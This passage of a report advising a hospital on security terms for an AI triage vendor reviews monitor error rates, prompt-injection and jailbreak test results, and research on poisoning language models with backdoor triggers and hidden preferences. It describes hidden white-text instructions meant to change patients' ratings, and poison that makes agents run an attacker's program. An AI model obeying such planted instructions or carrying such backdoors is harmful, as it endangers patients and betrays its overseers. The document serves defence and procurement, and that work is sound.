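Three numbers describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest requests that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real attacks. If *p* is the proportion of requests that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

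precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose a large service receives 10 million requests in a month, 100 of which are attacks. Its monitor detects 95% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would correctly flag 95 attacks, but it would also flag about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 legitimate requests. Its precision would therefore be just under 1%, and a reviewer would have to read about 106 alerts for every attack detected.

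Checking the month's alerts at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, the work of more than five full-time staff. Reviewers who find nothing in a hundred alerts may also start dismissing later ones too quickly. Improving the detection rate would hardly help, since even perfect detection would add only five true alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

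The hospital is in an easier position, because a nurse could check its three or so false alerts a day in a few minutes. A vendor with fifty such hospitals would have about 150 a day. It could block flagged messages automatically instead of paying people to read them, but then some honest patients' messages would not get through.

A contract that promises to "detect" attacks should specify both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. The monitor in the example misses five attacks a month, so its owner would repeatedly break a promise to detect them all. A monitor that flagged every message would keep that promise but be useless.

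A monitor's false-alarm rate is easier to check than its detection rate. Staff can review a sample of flagged messages and estimate how many were legitimate. Nobody can count the attacks a monitor missed in live traffic, so the vendor can only estimate the detection rate by planting test attacks, and the estimate depends on how good those attacks are.

### Classifiers on live traffic

The best published figures for classifiers on live traffic come from Anthropic's work against jailbreaks. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, a considerable burden for a busy service.

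A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a design that needs much less compute. A linear probe, which is a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while it writes, scores every conversation. It sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. Both stages read the request and answer together, because the earlier system judged each separately and missed some attacks that were recognisable only from the combination.

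Anthropic ran this system on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which normally means that the classifier scores requests without blocking them. It used 3.5% of the computation that the older classifiers needed and flagged 0.05% of requests. At that rate, 10 million requests would still produce 5,000 flags.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but they also report 0.073% for the older design on production traffic, so the fall in refusals is smaller than their comparison suggests. The new design's large improvement is in cost.

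Outside testers spent about 1,700 hours and made roughly 198,000 attempts to get the system to answer questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious vulnerability. None of them got answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. This is a strong result, although one vulnerability is too few to show precisely how much better the system is than its predecessors. Expert testers outside that programme defeated an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

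The results show that a company can inspect every conversation at modest cost, but these classifiers are designed to detect dangerous weapons information, so the results are not evidence that a monitor would detect an instruction hidden in a patient's letter. The probe needs access to the model's internal numbers, which the triage vendor has because it hosts the model. A vendor that used another company's model through an API would have to rely on that company to run the probe.

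Low refusal rates also depend on where a company sets its threshold. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively and said they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while the company worked to reduce false positives. (A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model.)

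A hospital should therefore ask for a false-positive rate measured on patients' messages. Patients writing to a triage service mention overdoses, infections and poisons far more often than people do in ordinary chats, so a classifier tuned on ordinary chats might block too many of the patients' messages.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

Tests of prompt injection are closer to the white-text letter. The security firm Gray Swan built one benchmark together with several AI developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. In each of its 37 scenarios, an AI agent doing a realistic task comes across hostile instructions. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, favouring those that worked against several models.

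Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. Among other developers' models, the best had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, so they are more independent than a developer's own, though developers helped create the benchmark.

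The Claude models had no monitor for prompt injection in these tests, so the figures measure how well the model itself ignores hostile instructions. A vendor should not present them as the detection rate of its monitoring. Each figure also applies only to the model tested, so a triage vendor that fine-tuned a different base model, or changed the one it had, would need its own results.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user types the instructions, and 97.13% of indirect attacks, in which the instructions are hidden in other material. The hospital faces indirect attacks, which succeeded 2.87% of the time in these tests. Cross also cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that showed how an indirect injection could take data without any action by the user.

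Results on a fixed set of attacks can go out of date quickly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, attackers in Gray Swan's test had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In the September system card, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. Gray Swan had added new attacks and scenarios by then, but the set-up had also changed, with an older model now answering some of the requests. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* reported that the company's latest models already scored too well on the common robustness tests for those tests to reveal much. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses that the tests no longer exposed.

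### Attackers who adapt

Defences that did well on fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapt. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security, and supplements them with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns to improve its attacks. In September, Anthropic published results for a new, stronger version of Shade, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

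Anthropic ran the tests with and without its prompt injection probes, which inspect results from outside tools before the model acts on them. Comparing the two separates the probes' contribution from the model's own resistance. The figures below are for models that reasoned before answering.

| Model | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, without probes | Scenarios with at least one success, with probes |
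|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1, the probes blocked more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But they fully protected only two more scenarios, because an attacker with 200 attempts needs just one to work. The probes cut successful attempts by 80% for Opus 5 but by only 19% for Sonnet 5, so a vendor that changes models cannot assume that its monitor will work equally well.

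These conditions favour the attacker. Shade had trained on the same scenarios it then attacked, while a real attacker knows the target system less well and risks detection with each attempt. At the hospital, only the nurse sees the rating, so a patient who tried several letters would also have to guess from the waiting time which one had worked. Monitoring by account is valuable here because it can stop someone from making 200 attempts.

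Test results can change within months as attackers get stronger. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment without extra safeguards, VentureBeat reported. By September, the new version of Shade could break all 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5, a later model. The tests differ, but the stronger attacker probably explains more of the change than any decline in the models.

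Results have improved in other settings. VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded in 57.1% of cases within 200 attempts, even with safeguards. In Anthropic's September test of the same kind of work, Shade succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in two of 14 scenarios, or about 14%. The probes did not change that result.

The coding test also showed that one safeguard can make a system easier to attack in a different way. A classifier meant to prevent misuse for hacking passes some of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and all the successful attacks came through it. None succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. If the triage vendor's filter sends suspicious messages to another model, the hospital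 should ask how well that model resists prompt injection.

Anthropic's best result came from its browser test, in which an agent reads web pages for a user. The agent ran in auto mode, which combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios. Without these safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded.

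If the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and not against auto mode, so an attacker who could study auto mode might do better. Anthropic has since replaced the model, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.

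### Whether a vendor can guarantee the result

Some security specialists conclude that no vendor can honestly guarantee protection against prompt injection. The security writer Bruce Schneier, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor based on office work such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider.

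Developers have become more optimistic. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in July 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The evidence supports his claim for ordinary attackers, and Schneier's statement is now more than a year old. But "very hard" is well short of a guarantee, and Shade's results against Opus 5 show how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's skill and persistence.

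Others treat monitoring as one layer among several. The OpenAI guidance that Penligent describes recommends designing a system so that a successful manipulation can do only limited harm, rather than relying on identifying every malicious input. The triage assistant, for example, would be able to read only the current patient's file and could not send messages or change records. A hidden instruction then could not make it reveal another patient's history, even if the monitor missed the instruction.

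Limited permissions would not stop the white-text letter, however, because it misuses the one thing the assistant must be able to do, suggest a rating. The hospital needs another check on those ratings. A nurse could compare urgent ratings with the patient's own description, at least when the queue is short. The vendor could also strip out text that a human reader couldn't see. It can reasonably promise this because a fixed rule can compare the text in the file with the visible page, without judging anyone's intentions. A patient could still write the instruction in plain sight, but then the nurse might notice it.

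Layered safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If two each stop 90% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. If the same wording gets past both, 10% may get through. A vendor that uses two similar classifiers should therefore test them together before claiming the benefit of two layers. Pairing a classifier with strict limits on permissions is safer, because clever wording cannot give the assistant access it does not have.

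The two sides would want different kinds of proof. Someone who shares Schneier's view would probably accept only a design that works for every possible input, like the separation of commands and data in a database query. Testing could not show this, because it covers only the attacks that someone tried. People who favour layers would accept a measured fall in successful attacks, as long as the testers knew about the monitor and had time to adapt to it. They would also want an acceptable false-positive rate on real patients' messages, and evidence that any attack that got through could do little damage.

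The fall from 56.87% to 12.80% in Anthropic's coding test is good evidence that a monitor is worth requiring, but the successful attacks in 36 of 40 scenarios are equally good evidence that a vendor should not guarantee the monitor's results. The hospital can reasonably insist that the vendor run a monitor on messages, attachments and ratings, have skilled attackers test it, and disclose both error rates. If the vendor offers to detect every attack, the hospital should ask what evidence could support that promise.

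## Can training-data sanitisation be promised?

Monitoring patients' messages cannot undo what the triage model learned in training, so the hospital depends on how the vendor cleaned the training data. Because sanitisation can mean removing planted samples or removing personal data and secrets, a vendor could do only one of these and still truthfully say that it had sanitised the data.

### How many planted samples an attacker needs

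In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If true, this would make large models very hard to poison. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

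The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on models of every size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the triage vendor does. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, because the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw.

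But gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the largest of these models is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poisoned documents linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. When 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned and the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, the largest agent issued the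 command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. It did as well as an unpoisoned model on ordinary tests.

With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the rate was 1.4%. This comes from a single training run, and another run with twenty times as much poison had a rate of 0.8%, so the figure is noisy. But it suggests that 250 documents would not be enough for every behaviour.

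*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested poison that made models favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, it shifted the largest model's preferences by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after assistant training. Smaller models kept more of the effect, whereas larger models kept more in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. The two teams planted different behaviours and measured them differently, so a vendor cannot cite either result as proof that its own fine-tuning has removed a backdoor.

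All of these were laboratory attacks. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes prompt injection as often the more pressing risk for medical systems that look up documents or act as agents. The hospital could reasonably put more effort into input monitoring, but it should not ignore poisoning, because a poisoned model can look normal in every test the hospital is likely to run.

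### Poisoned medical text

In a study published in Nature Medicine in January 2025, researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, simulated an attack on the Pile, a public collection of training text, by adding false medical information written by AI. Corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medically harmful answers. The standard open benchmarks for medical models did not detect the poisoned models, so a hospital could not rely on a vendor's good benchmark scores to rule out poisoning.

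The team also showed that an attacker could hide a fake article in a web page's invisible code. This resembles the white-text letter, but it targets the program that collects pages for training.

As a remedy, NYU Langone's researchers compared models' answers with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. The method suits factual statements, such as a claim that a drug treats a disease. It would be harder to apply to the triage assistant, whose answer may be the single word "urgent".

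### Why a percentage is a weak promise

Suppose a vendor promises that its training data is 99.999% clean. The poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so a corpus of *T* tokens could contain

0.00001 × *T* / 1,680

such documents without breaking the promise.

| Size of corpus | Poisoned tokens allowed | Poisoned documents allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 120,000 | About 70 |
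| 260 billion tokens | 2.6 million | About 1,500 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 10 million | About 6,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 100 million | About 60,000 |

For the smallest corpus, the promise is strict enough to stop the gibberish attack, since the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. For a corpus of a trillion tokens, it allows about 24 times the 250 documents that worked. The vendor would have to promise that more than 99.99996% of that larger corpus was clean to keep the number of poisoned documents below 250.

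Nobody could check that by sampling. If the documents average 1,000 tokens, a trillion-token corpus has a billion of them. A reviewer would have to read about 12 million randomly chosen documents to have a 95% chance of coming across at least one of the 250, and would then have to recognise it.

A promise stated as a number of documents rather than a percentage would be more relevant to some attacks but no easier to keep, because a vendor that could count the poisoned documents would already have removed them. For other attacks, the percentage matters. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 were as effective as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. No single figure covers both kinds of attack, so the vendor would do better to promise specific checks on the data.

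### What each check can detect

Provenance records show where each batch of data came from, when the vendor collected it and who could have changed it, but not whether a document is trustworthy. They are most useful after someone finds a planted sample, because the vendor can then look for others from the same source. Graf and colleagues suggest using the records before training too, by giving less weight to web pages where anyone can post a comment without logging in.

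A source allow-list admits data only from named sources. It excludes anonymous web pages, but it still lets in manipulated text from the sources on it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which many developers would probably put on their list.

Hashing computes a short fingerprint of a file, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file. It catches tampering that happens after the vendor records the fingerprint, including when an attacker buys an expired web address from a published dataset and replaces the content. It does not detect poisoning that was already in a document when the vendor first downloaded it.

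Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated text, so it would stop an attacker who posted the same paragraph thousands of times. But Hu and colleagues had an AI model write their poisoned text on thousands of topics in 50 styles, from forum answers to technical manuals, which left few copies to find.

Developers also filter web text for quality. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison would get through by simulating comments on real web pages and running the pages through an open-source pipeline. They found comment systems on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for format, language and quality. Adding deduplication made no difference. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the corpus would have to try roughly 190,000 pages and post more than 6,000 comments.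 Automated software could do this, although the estimate depends on one pipeline and excludes any bot defences on the websites.

Filters for poisoned training data vary greatly in how well they work. Draganov and colleagues first confirmed that their filters caught an ordinary backdoor triggered by an odd word. They then tried a subtler attack, in which they told a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target, but models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour it.

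*TraceGuard* (2026) reports much better results on multimodal data, which combines text with other material such as images.

| Filter | Poison | Poisoned samples caught | Clean samples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency (Draganov and colleagues) | Backdoor with a trigger word | 100% | 0.0% |
| AI judge (Draganov and colleagues) | Backdoor with a trigger word | 100% | 6.0% |
| Word frequency (Draganov and colleagues) | Hidden preference | 4.1% to 5.1% | 3.6% |
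| AI judge (Draganov and colleagues) | Hidden preference | 0.1% to 1.2% | 7.8% |
| *TraceGuard* | 19 poisoned multimodal datasets | 98.4% on average | 5.4% on average |

These filters did about as well against the hidden preference as discarding samples at random. When the researchers told the AI judge exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted, it still caught no more than 5.8%. Having another model rewrite every answer did not reliably stop the attack either.

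A filter that catches 98.4% of poisoned samples would be valuable if it worked as well on text. It would miss about four of 250 poisoned documents, and an attacker would have to plant over 15,000 for 250 to survive. False alarms matter less here than in a live monitor, since a developer can usually do without 5% of its data. The hospital should still ask what the filter discards, because records of rare diseases may look as unusual as planted samples.

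Results from one dataset may not carry over to another. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most of the filters tested found none of 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 genuine ones, and even the most promising missed more than half. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) examined filters for documents that a model looks up while answering, but the same caution applies to training data. Deleting a telltale opening from the poisoned passages raised one filter's miss rate from 19.1% to 76.3%. Of 21 published evaluations, 12 gave no false-positive rate for the setting the filter would use. A vendor that quotes a detection rate should therefore also state the false-positive rate at the same setting and describe the poisoned examples used in the test.

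### Testing the finished model and retraining it

A vendor can search the trained model for hidden triggers instead of searching the data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor. It prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious strings and tests whether they affect the model as a trigger would. Signs of a trigger include unusually predictable answers and the model's attention to the string being almost independent of the rest of the prompt.

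Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with planted backdoors. Microsoft says the scanner was effective and had a low false-positive rate, but its announcement gives no figures, so a hospital cannot tell from it how many backdoors the scanner would miss.

The method works best when the trigger always produces the same answer, and Microsoft cautions against treating it as a "silver bullet". A trigger may be harder to find if it is a topic rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor involving obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to it. A clean scan is therefore useful evidence about only some backdoors, and the vendor should specify which.

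If the vendor finds poisoned data, the surest remedy is to restore a copy of the model from before the poisoned training, remove the bad samples and train again. This requires the earlier copy, the dataset and records of what went into it, so the vendor has to save them before anything goes wrong. A triage vendor can reasonably promise to repeat its own fine-tuning, but it probably could not afford to retrain the base model.

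### Personal data and secrets

Language models sometimes memorise passages as they learn to predict the next piece of text. An attacker may recover a memorised passage by giving the model its opening words. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times, so deduplicating the training data does more to protect privacy than to stop an attacker who poisons the data carefully.

An attacker who knows nothing about the content of fine-tuning data can still extract some of it. Microsoft found in February 2026 that researchers could make backdoored models reproduce parts of their training data by prompting them with only the special markers that structure a chat. The recovered text matched the poisoned examples more closely than the clean ones, so the result does not show that every patient's record is equally exposed.

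Scrubbing removes or replaces personal data and secrets before training. It works best on items with a fixed format, such as telephone numbers and many access keys. If the hospital supplies 200,000 messages with an average of five identifying details each, software that finds 99% of the details would still leave 10,000. It may also miss descriptions that identify someone without a name, such as a reference to the town's only lighthouse keeper. De-identifying records to the HIPAA standard reduces this risk but does not protect against planted samples.

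Differential privacy takes another approach by limiting how much any one record can influence the model. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record, and let *M* be the training method. The method is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*] + *δ*.

A small *ε* means the model would have come out much the same without the record, which makes memorisation and membership inference difficult. The second number, *δ*, allows for a small probability that the limit fails. In practice, the developer caps the effect of each example on each training step and adds random noise.

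A vendor that promises "differential privacy" without stating *ε* has promised very little. Ignoring *δ*, an *ε* of 1 lets one record change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 2.7, while an *ε* of 8 allows a factor of almost 3,000. The hospital also has to know what counts as a record. If each message is a record with an *ε* of 0.5, a patient who sent 20 messages has an *ε* of 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000. The promise should therefore cover all of a patient's messages together.

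Because of the same multiplication, differential privacy is not a dependable defence against poisoning. Even with an *ε* of 0.1 per record, 250 planted records together have an *ε* of 25, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. Stronger privacy also limits what a model can learn from any one patient, so the model may learn little about a disease that only one patient had.

### Which data the vendor controls

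The vendor has the most control over the hospital's fine-tuning records. It can hash them on arrival, scrub them, and check new messages before adding them to the training set. It can also limit how many samples it accepts from each account. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 50 patient accounts to plant 250 messages.

The vendor's care matters most when a system keeps learning after release, since all the real poisoning cases in NIST's taxonomy involved such systems. If the triage assistant automatically retrains on patients' messages, strangers can write part of its training data. The vendor can reasonably promise not to retrain on those messages without a review. The hospital shares responsibility, because the vendor cannot tell whether someone altered a record before the hospital sent it.

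The vendor may also add invented cases, purchased datasets or records from other customers. It can promise to document these sources and apply the same checks, though it depends on its suppliers' honesty. If it uses another company's model to write the invented cases, the work of Draganov and colleagues suggests that a hidden preference could pass from that model to the assistant even if the cases contain no suspicious wording. Pooling customers' records is also risky. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* describes how one contributor can use poisoned examples to extract proprietary data from a jointly trained model. A vendor can avoid this by fine-tuning a separate model for each hospital.

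The base model's corpus is different because the triage vendor may never have seen it. The vendor hosts the model and has its parameters, so it can record a hash of the version it uses, scan that version for triggers and promise to replace it if someone discovers a backdoor. It can also ask the base-model company how it chose and filtered its data, and try to get a matching commitment by contract.

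The vendor cannot honestly certify that the training corpus contains no planted samples or personal data. It might still agree to a warranty covering "all training data" to win the hospital's business. The warranty could help decide who pays if the base model turns out to be poisoned, but the hospital should not treat it as evidence that anyone has checked the data.

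## Writing the four measures into a security exhibit

The hospital needs promises that its vendor can keep and that someone can check. In the exhibit below, Part A names a general baseline by document and version, and Part B is a schedule of the four measures. The clauses are illustrations, not legal advice, and their figures are examples for a hospital whose patients send about 3,000 messages a day.

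### Part A: the general baseline

> A1. The Vendor shall implement the moderate security baseline and the privacy baseline in NIST SP 800-53B (2020), and controls SC-5(2), SC-5(3), SC-7(10), SI-15 and SR-4 in NIST SP 800-53, Revision 5.
>
> A2. The Vendor shall treat the Model, its training data, its inputs and its ratings as part of the system these controls protect. Under SC-5, denial-of-service attacks include requests that exhaust the Model's computing capacity. Under SC-7(10), exfiltration includes copying the Model through ordinary queries.
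>
> A3. The Vendor's HIPAA risk analysis shall cover overload, prompt injection, poisoned training data and model extraction. The Vendor shall give the Hospital the results.

A1 names the edition, so a later NIST revision does not apply until both sides adopt it. A2 specifies what the controls mean for AI, which is not clear from their titles. A3 builds on an analysis the vendor must do anyway. The definition of "Model" should include the fine-tuned version and any backup copies.

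### Controls, test results and outcomes

The vendor could promise to run a control, such as a filter that scans every attachment. It could promise a test result, such as skilled testers getting past the filter in at most one attempt in ten. Or it could promise an outcome, such as no hidden instruction ever changing a patient's rating.

The hospital cares most about outcomes, but a vendor cannot honestly guarantee an outcome it does not control. A promise to run a security measure is easier to check, but the measure may achieve little, since a vendor can run a filter that catches almost nothing. The table lists the promises that the evidence supports.

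| Measure | Control | Test result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| API rate limiting | Yes | Yes | Yes for the cap itself, but not for preventing copying |
| Adversarial input monitoring | Yes | Yes, against a stated kind of attacker | No |
| Training-data sanitisation (malicious samples) | Yes, for data the vendor handles | Only for the kinds of poison tested | No |
| Training-data sanitisation (personal data) | Yes | Yes, using invented records | No, though differential privacy can set a mathematical limit |
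| Model extraction defences | Yes | Yes, as the number of answers testers collect before detection | No |

The vendor can guarantee that no account exceeds its message cap because software can count messages, but someone trying to copy the model can open more accounts. Anthropic's probes blocked most prompt injections in its coding test but fully protected few scenarios, which supports promising a test result rather than an outcome. Filters for planted training samples caught nearly all of one kind of poisoned data and almost none of another, so the vendor should promise to run specific checks.

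A vendor might still accept an outcome promise as insurance, agreeing to pay if the model is poisoned, whoever is at fault. That could be worth buying, but it would not make the model safer for patients.

A security exhibit that promises a test result should allow for chance. Suppose testers make 200 attempts and the vendor fails if more than 20 (10%) succeed. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, a vendor whose true rate is 8% would fail about one test in eight, and one whose true rate is 12% would pass nearly a quarter of the time. The exhibit should therefore first require the vendor to fix the problem and retest, and allow termination only after repeated failures.

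### Part B: the four measures

> B1. Rate limiting. The Vendor shall accept no more than 20 messages and 20,000 words, including attachments, from a patient account in any 24-hour period. In an account's first 24 hours, the limit is five messages. When a patient reaches the limit, the Service shall show them the Hospital's telephone number and the emergency number.

"Any 24-hour period" matters because a limit that resets at midnight would allow 40 messages within a few minutes around midnight. If the hospital's website sends every message through one account, the hospital must attach a code for each patient, or the vendor cannot apply the limit. Before settling on 20, the hospital should check its own records to see how many genuine patients would exceed it.

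> B2. Input monitoring. Before the Model reads a message or attachment, the Vendor shall remove any text invisible to a human reader and inspect the rest for instructions aimed at the Model. The Vendor shall send each flagged message, unrated, to a nurse within five minutes. It shall flag no more than 0.1% of honest messages each month. Twice a year, testers who know how the monitor works shall make at least 200 attempts to change a rating. The Vendor fails if more than 10% of these attempts succeed.

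At 90,000 messages a month, the false-positive limit allows about 90 wrongly flagged messages. The nurses can count these because they see everything the monitor flags. The 10% ceiling is harder to choose in advance, so the hospital should run a first test before signing and base the ceiling on the result. National Law Review recommends letting the customer run red-team tests and agreeing on acceptance criteria before the system goes live.

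> B3. Training data. (a) Before training on a record, the Vendor shall log its source and hash and check whether it was planted. The Vendor shall use no more than five samples from any patient account, and shall not retrain on patients' messages until a named reviewer approves them. (b) After that check, the Vendor shall mix in records of 100 invented patients and then remove names, contact details, account numbers and access keys. It shall test whether the finished Model reveals the invented records. (c) The Vendor shall record the base model's hash, scan the model for backdoors before use, and stop using it if anyone shows that it contains one.

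The order of (a) and (b) matters because account numbers help the vendor trace samples planted by one person. Some of the invented patients should have identifying descriptions instead of names, because removal software is more likely to miss descriptions. If the model reveals none of the 100, the true rate for similar records could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

> B4. Model extraction. The Vendor shall compare accounts for signs that someone is collecting answers to copy the Model. It shall investigate any group of linked accounts that obtains 2,500 answers in 30 days. It shall omit confidence scores from answers. Once a year, testers using 50 accounts shall try to collect as many answers as they can before the Vendor detects them.

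Under the limits in B1, the testers could collect 250 answers on the first day and 1,000 on each later day. They would have 2,250 after three days and pass 2,500 on the fourth. The hospital cannot know how many answers it would take to make a useful copy, so it should treat 2,500 as a reason to investigate and not as a safe amount.

The next table sets out the evidence and remedies for each clause.

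| Clause | Evidence from the vendor | Remedy if the vendor fails |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Monthly record of the settings; result of sending a 21st message from a test account | Correction within two working days; no charge for messages above the limit |
| B2 | Monthly counts of flagged and wrongly flagged messages; the testers' summary | Repair and retest within 30 days; no fees if the hospital suspends the assistant meanwhile; termination and a refund after a second failure |
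| B3 | Source log and hashes; the filter's detection and false-positive rates at the same setting; results for the invented patients | Return to the last sound version and retraining at the vendor's expense |
| B4 | Report on the yearly exercise; log of investigations | Closure of the accounts; preservation of evidence; help in pursuing the copier |

The hospital also needs a clause on money, because a court could class its losses as consequential, as in the Silverpop case.

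> B5. The costs of investigating an AI Security Incident, reviewing affected patients' cases and retraining the Model are direct losses, as is the Hospital's loss from a copied Model. A separate liability cap of three times the annual fees applies to these losses.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council offers sample wording that exempts "breaches of confidentiality or data security" from the vendor's cap. A poisoned model that gives wrong ratings might not count as either kind of breach, so B5 describes the losses without relying on those categories. The parties could also agree in advance on a reasonable estimate of a copied model's value, which is hard to prove.

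### Connecting terms

> C1. Part B sets minimum requirements and does not limit Part A or the Vendor's duty to guard against other reasonably foreseeable attacks.
>
> C2. If two terms conflict, the stricter one prevails, subject to D1 to D4. This exhibit prevails over the Vendor's online terms and policies.
>
> C3. The parties shall review Part B every 12 months, and within 30 days of an AI Security Incident or a material change to the Model. The existing terms continue until the parties agree on new ones.
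>
> C4. The Vendor shall obtain matching commitments from the base-model supplier. If it cannot, it shall tell the Hospital before signature which commitments are missing and what it will do instead.

C1 answers the objection that a list excludes whatever it leaves out, such as attacks on a memory that the vendor adds later.

The second sentence of C2 has a precedent in federal purchasing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US agencies, has a new clause for contracts involving large language models. The clause overrides conflicting vendor policies and click-through terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Without such a rule, the hospital could negotiate a limit of 20 messages and then find that the terms on the vendor's website allow the vendor to change it.

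The review cycle in C3 follows National Law Review's advice to repeat the risk assessment at least once a year, and sooner if the model changes materially. The hospital could also ask for a right to stay on a tested version. Bridge and colleagues propose that this right last 12 months from the version's general release, and that the vendor then give 90 days' notice before withdrawing it. But an old version may keep an old weakness, so the vendor should remain free to add defences outside the model, such as filters.

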